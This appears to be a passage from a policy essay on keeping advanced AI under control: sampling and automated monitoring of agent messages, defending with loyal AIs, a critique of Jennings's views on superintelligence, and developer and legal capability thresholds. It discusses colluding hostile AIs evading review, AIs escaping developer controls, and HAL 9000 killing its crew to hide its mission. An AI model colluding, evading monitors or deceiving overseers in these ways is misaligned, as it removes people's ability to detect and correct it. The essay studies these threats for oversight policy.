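Reviewers could read a random sample of messages instead, which works much better against many AIs working together than against one working alone. Suppose 12,000 reviewers read one message in every 10,000. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the sample would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a single AI left only ten incriminating messages, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. In both cases, a reviewer would still have to recognise the message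 as incriminating before the AIs acted.

Extra reviewers don't help if none of them can see what is wrong with a plan. They could refuse to approve anything they did not understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit of a cleverer AI, and their competitors might be less strict.

Other programs can do some of the reading. OpenAI monitors Astra with programs that check its reasoning and actions and stop it automatically if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power. This approach is promising for handling a large volume of work, because a monitor can work as fast as the model it watches. It is less promising when the work is difficult, since OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that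 models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### Defending with other AIs

Defenders could counter a large number of hostile AIs with a large number of loyal ones, unless nearly all AIs turned against people together. A single AI far better than any other would be harder to counter, because defenders would have only weaker AIs to use against it. These might need thousands of times as many tokens to do the same work, as GPT-4o would have needed in the AI Security Institute's tests.

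Companies can reduce the problem by giving defenders their best models first, so that flaws can be repaired before attackers find them. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more people doing defensive work. Defenders could not safely rely on a model that had itself turned hostile, but the repairs would still help, because even a cleverer attacker cannot use a flaw that has been fixed.

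Limits on computing power could weaken this defence, because the loyal AIs would obey them and a hostile AI running in secret would not. A cap would leave the balance between the two sides unchanged if it halved the number of AIs on both.

### Jennings on "super-equipped" intelligence

Bernard Jennings argues that policymakers should stop preparing for a higher kind of intelligence, because there is no such thing. Researchers describe a superintelligent AI as having faster hardware, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and the ability to improve itself. Jennings argues that these are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking, just as a crane lifts more than a person but is still only lifting. He calls the result "super-equipped intelligence".

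Jennings defines intelligence as the ability to resolve incoherence under constraint, for example by acting sensibly on incomplete information or conflicting demands. He thinks there are exactly eight ways, or modes, of doing this, which arise from three types of constraint and four mechanisms for dealing with them. A mind that used all eight as well as possible would be at a ceiling. More computing power could help it achieve more, but would not give it a new way to think.

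Three types of constraint and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so Jennings needs a good reason to leave out four of them. He also needs to show that there is no fifth mechanism. He challenges critics to describe a ninth mode, but their failure would be weak evidence that none exists, since they would not think of a mode that is inaccessible to human minds.

Even a complete list would not set much of a limit, because engineers can build any digital circuit from one simple component, the NAND gate, and some of those circuits can do far more than others. Jennings adds that a result nobody could ever explain to people would not count as intelligent. This rules out incomprehensible intelligence by definition, but a working weapon would be no less dangerous if nobody could explain it.

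Jennings still takes the remaining danger seriously. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to complete a mission and hide its purpose from the crew, and resolves the conflict by killing them. HAL can do this with badly adjusted priorities, electronic speed and control of the life support, without any mysterious kind of thought. Jennings thinks an AI with a similar fault could damage a whole civilisation before anyone noticed. But he regards such faults as familiar, because people have them too, so he expects researchers can study them and build systems to catch them early. He thinks talk of superintelligence encourages fatalism.

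An AI need not be incomprehensible to be dangerous, and engineers can make more progress on a fault they understand. But they may know about a type of fault and still not have time to correct it. OpenAI's reversed training reward was an ordinary programming mistake, but it went uncorrected while the staff were asleep. If an AI works at 50 times human speed and an engineer takes ten minutes to answer an alarm, the AI has had the equivalent of more than eight hours to act. An automatic monitor could react sooner, but only if its designers had anticipated the fault. Even if Jennings is right about the eight modes, the danger may also be unfamiliar, as gunpowder was to Wentworth's medieval lord.

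### Danger in developers' own rules

OpenAI comes closest to making the distinction part of its rules. Under its framework, a model reaches a High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold if it presents a "qualitatively new threat vector" with "no ready precedent". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Critical threshold requires a new kind of threat, which could come from an AI that thinks in quite ordinary ways.

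| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Degree, kind or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Help someone with basic technical training make a known threat | Neither |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without people | Neither, though a new threat may be unforeseeable |
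| Cybersecurity, High | Remove what now limits the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating them | Mostly degree |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devise and carry out new strategies of attack from a general goal | Neither for the flaws; closer to kind for the strategies |
| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assigned to every OpenAI researcher | Degree |
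| Self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Either for the scientist; degree for the time |

In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. Either condition in the table would have been enough, and the evidence OpenAI described mostly concerned the first. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. Skilled people do such work too, so the decision does not imply that Astra has a new kind of mind. The thresholds may change, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

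Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are also based on results, in this case how much a model would help people make such weapons. The company has taken a similar approach in a draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

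This test would cover both the copied experts and the strategist. The word "foreseeable" could cause problems, however, because the strategist is dangerous partly because nobody foresees its plans. Much would depend on whether officials had to foresee the particular attack or only the general type of harm.

### Danger in law and public proposals

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can designate other models on grounds that include their number of users. The training threshold is a rough indicator of how good each copy of a model is, although it looks like a measure of degree. It does not count how many copies run, or how fast. It would treat two companies that trained the same model alike, even if one ran a hundred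 copies and the other ran a hundred million. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's machines for running its models could do 10^25 operations every day in 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrases this as AI "vastly more capable than humans", which sounds like a higher standard.

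The definition concerns performance, so it doesn't depend on whether an AI is better than humans in degree or in kind. But "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. If each copy of a model is only as good as a human expert, no copy outperforms the best specialist, so a law with this wording might not cover the model even if a hundred million copies of it could take over. "Essentially all" might also exclude an AI that had only the abilities needed for a takeover.

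In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", because something far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its makers had given it the right aims. This is a worry about quality. As part of the measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that all developers should use it. The usual formula is

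log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Lower scores are better.

Free Press Journal reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, the change from 0.99 to 0.76 raised the typical probability only from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects more new abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be. A small difference in degree can therefore bring abilities that nobody predicted, and regulators would have to set a limit without knowing which score was dangerous.

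Another weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges according to Mint's *Explained*, is that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date. Perplexity may still be a better guide to quality than computing power. A commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. But a limit on perplexity would let developers run as many copied experts as their chips allowed, so it would work best alongside a cap on running them.

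Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed banning AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar puts it in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). This is close to a ban on passing the capability threshold, and would apply whether the AI's power came from numbers or from better thinking. But officials would have to judge whether people could control a system before anyone had built it, and that would depend on the defences as well as the AI.
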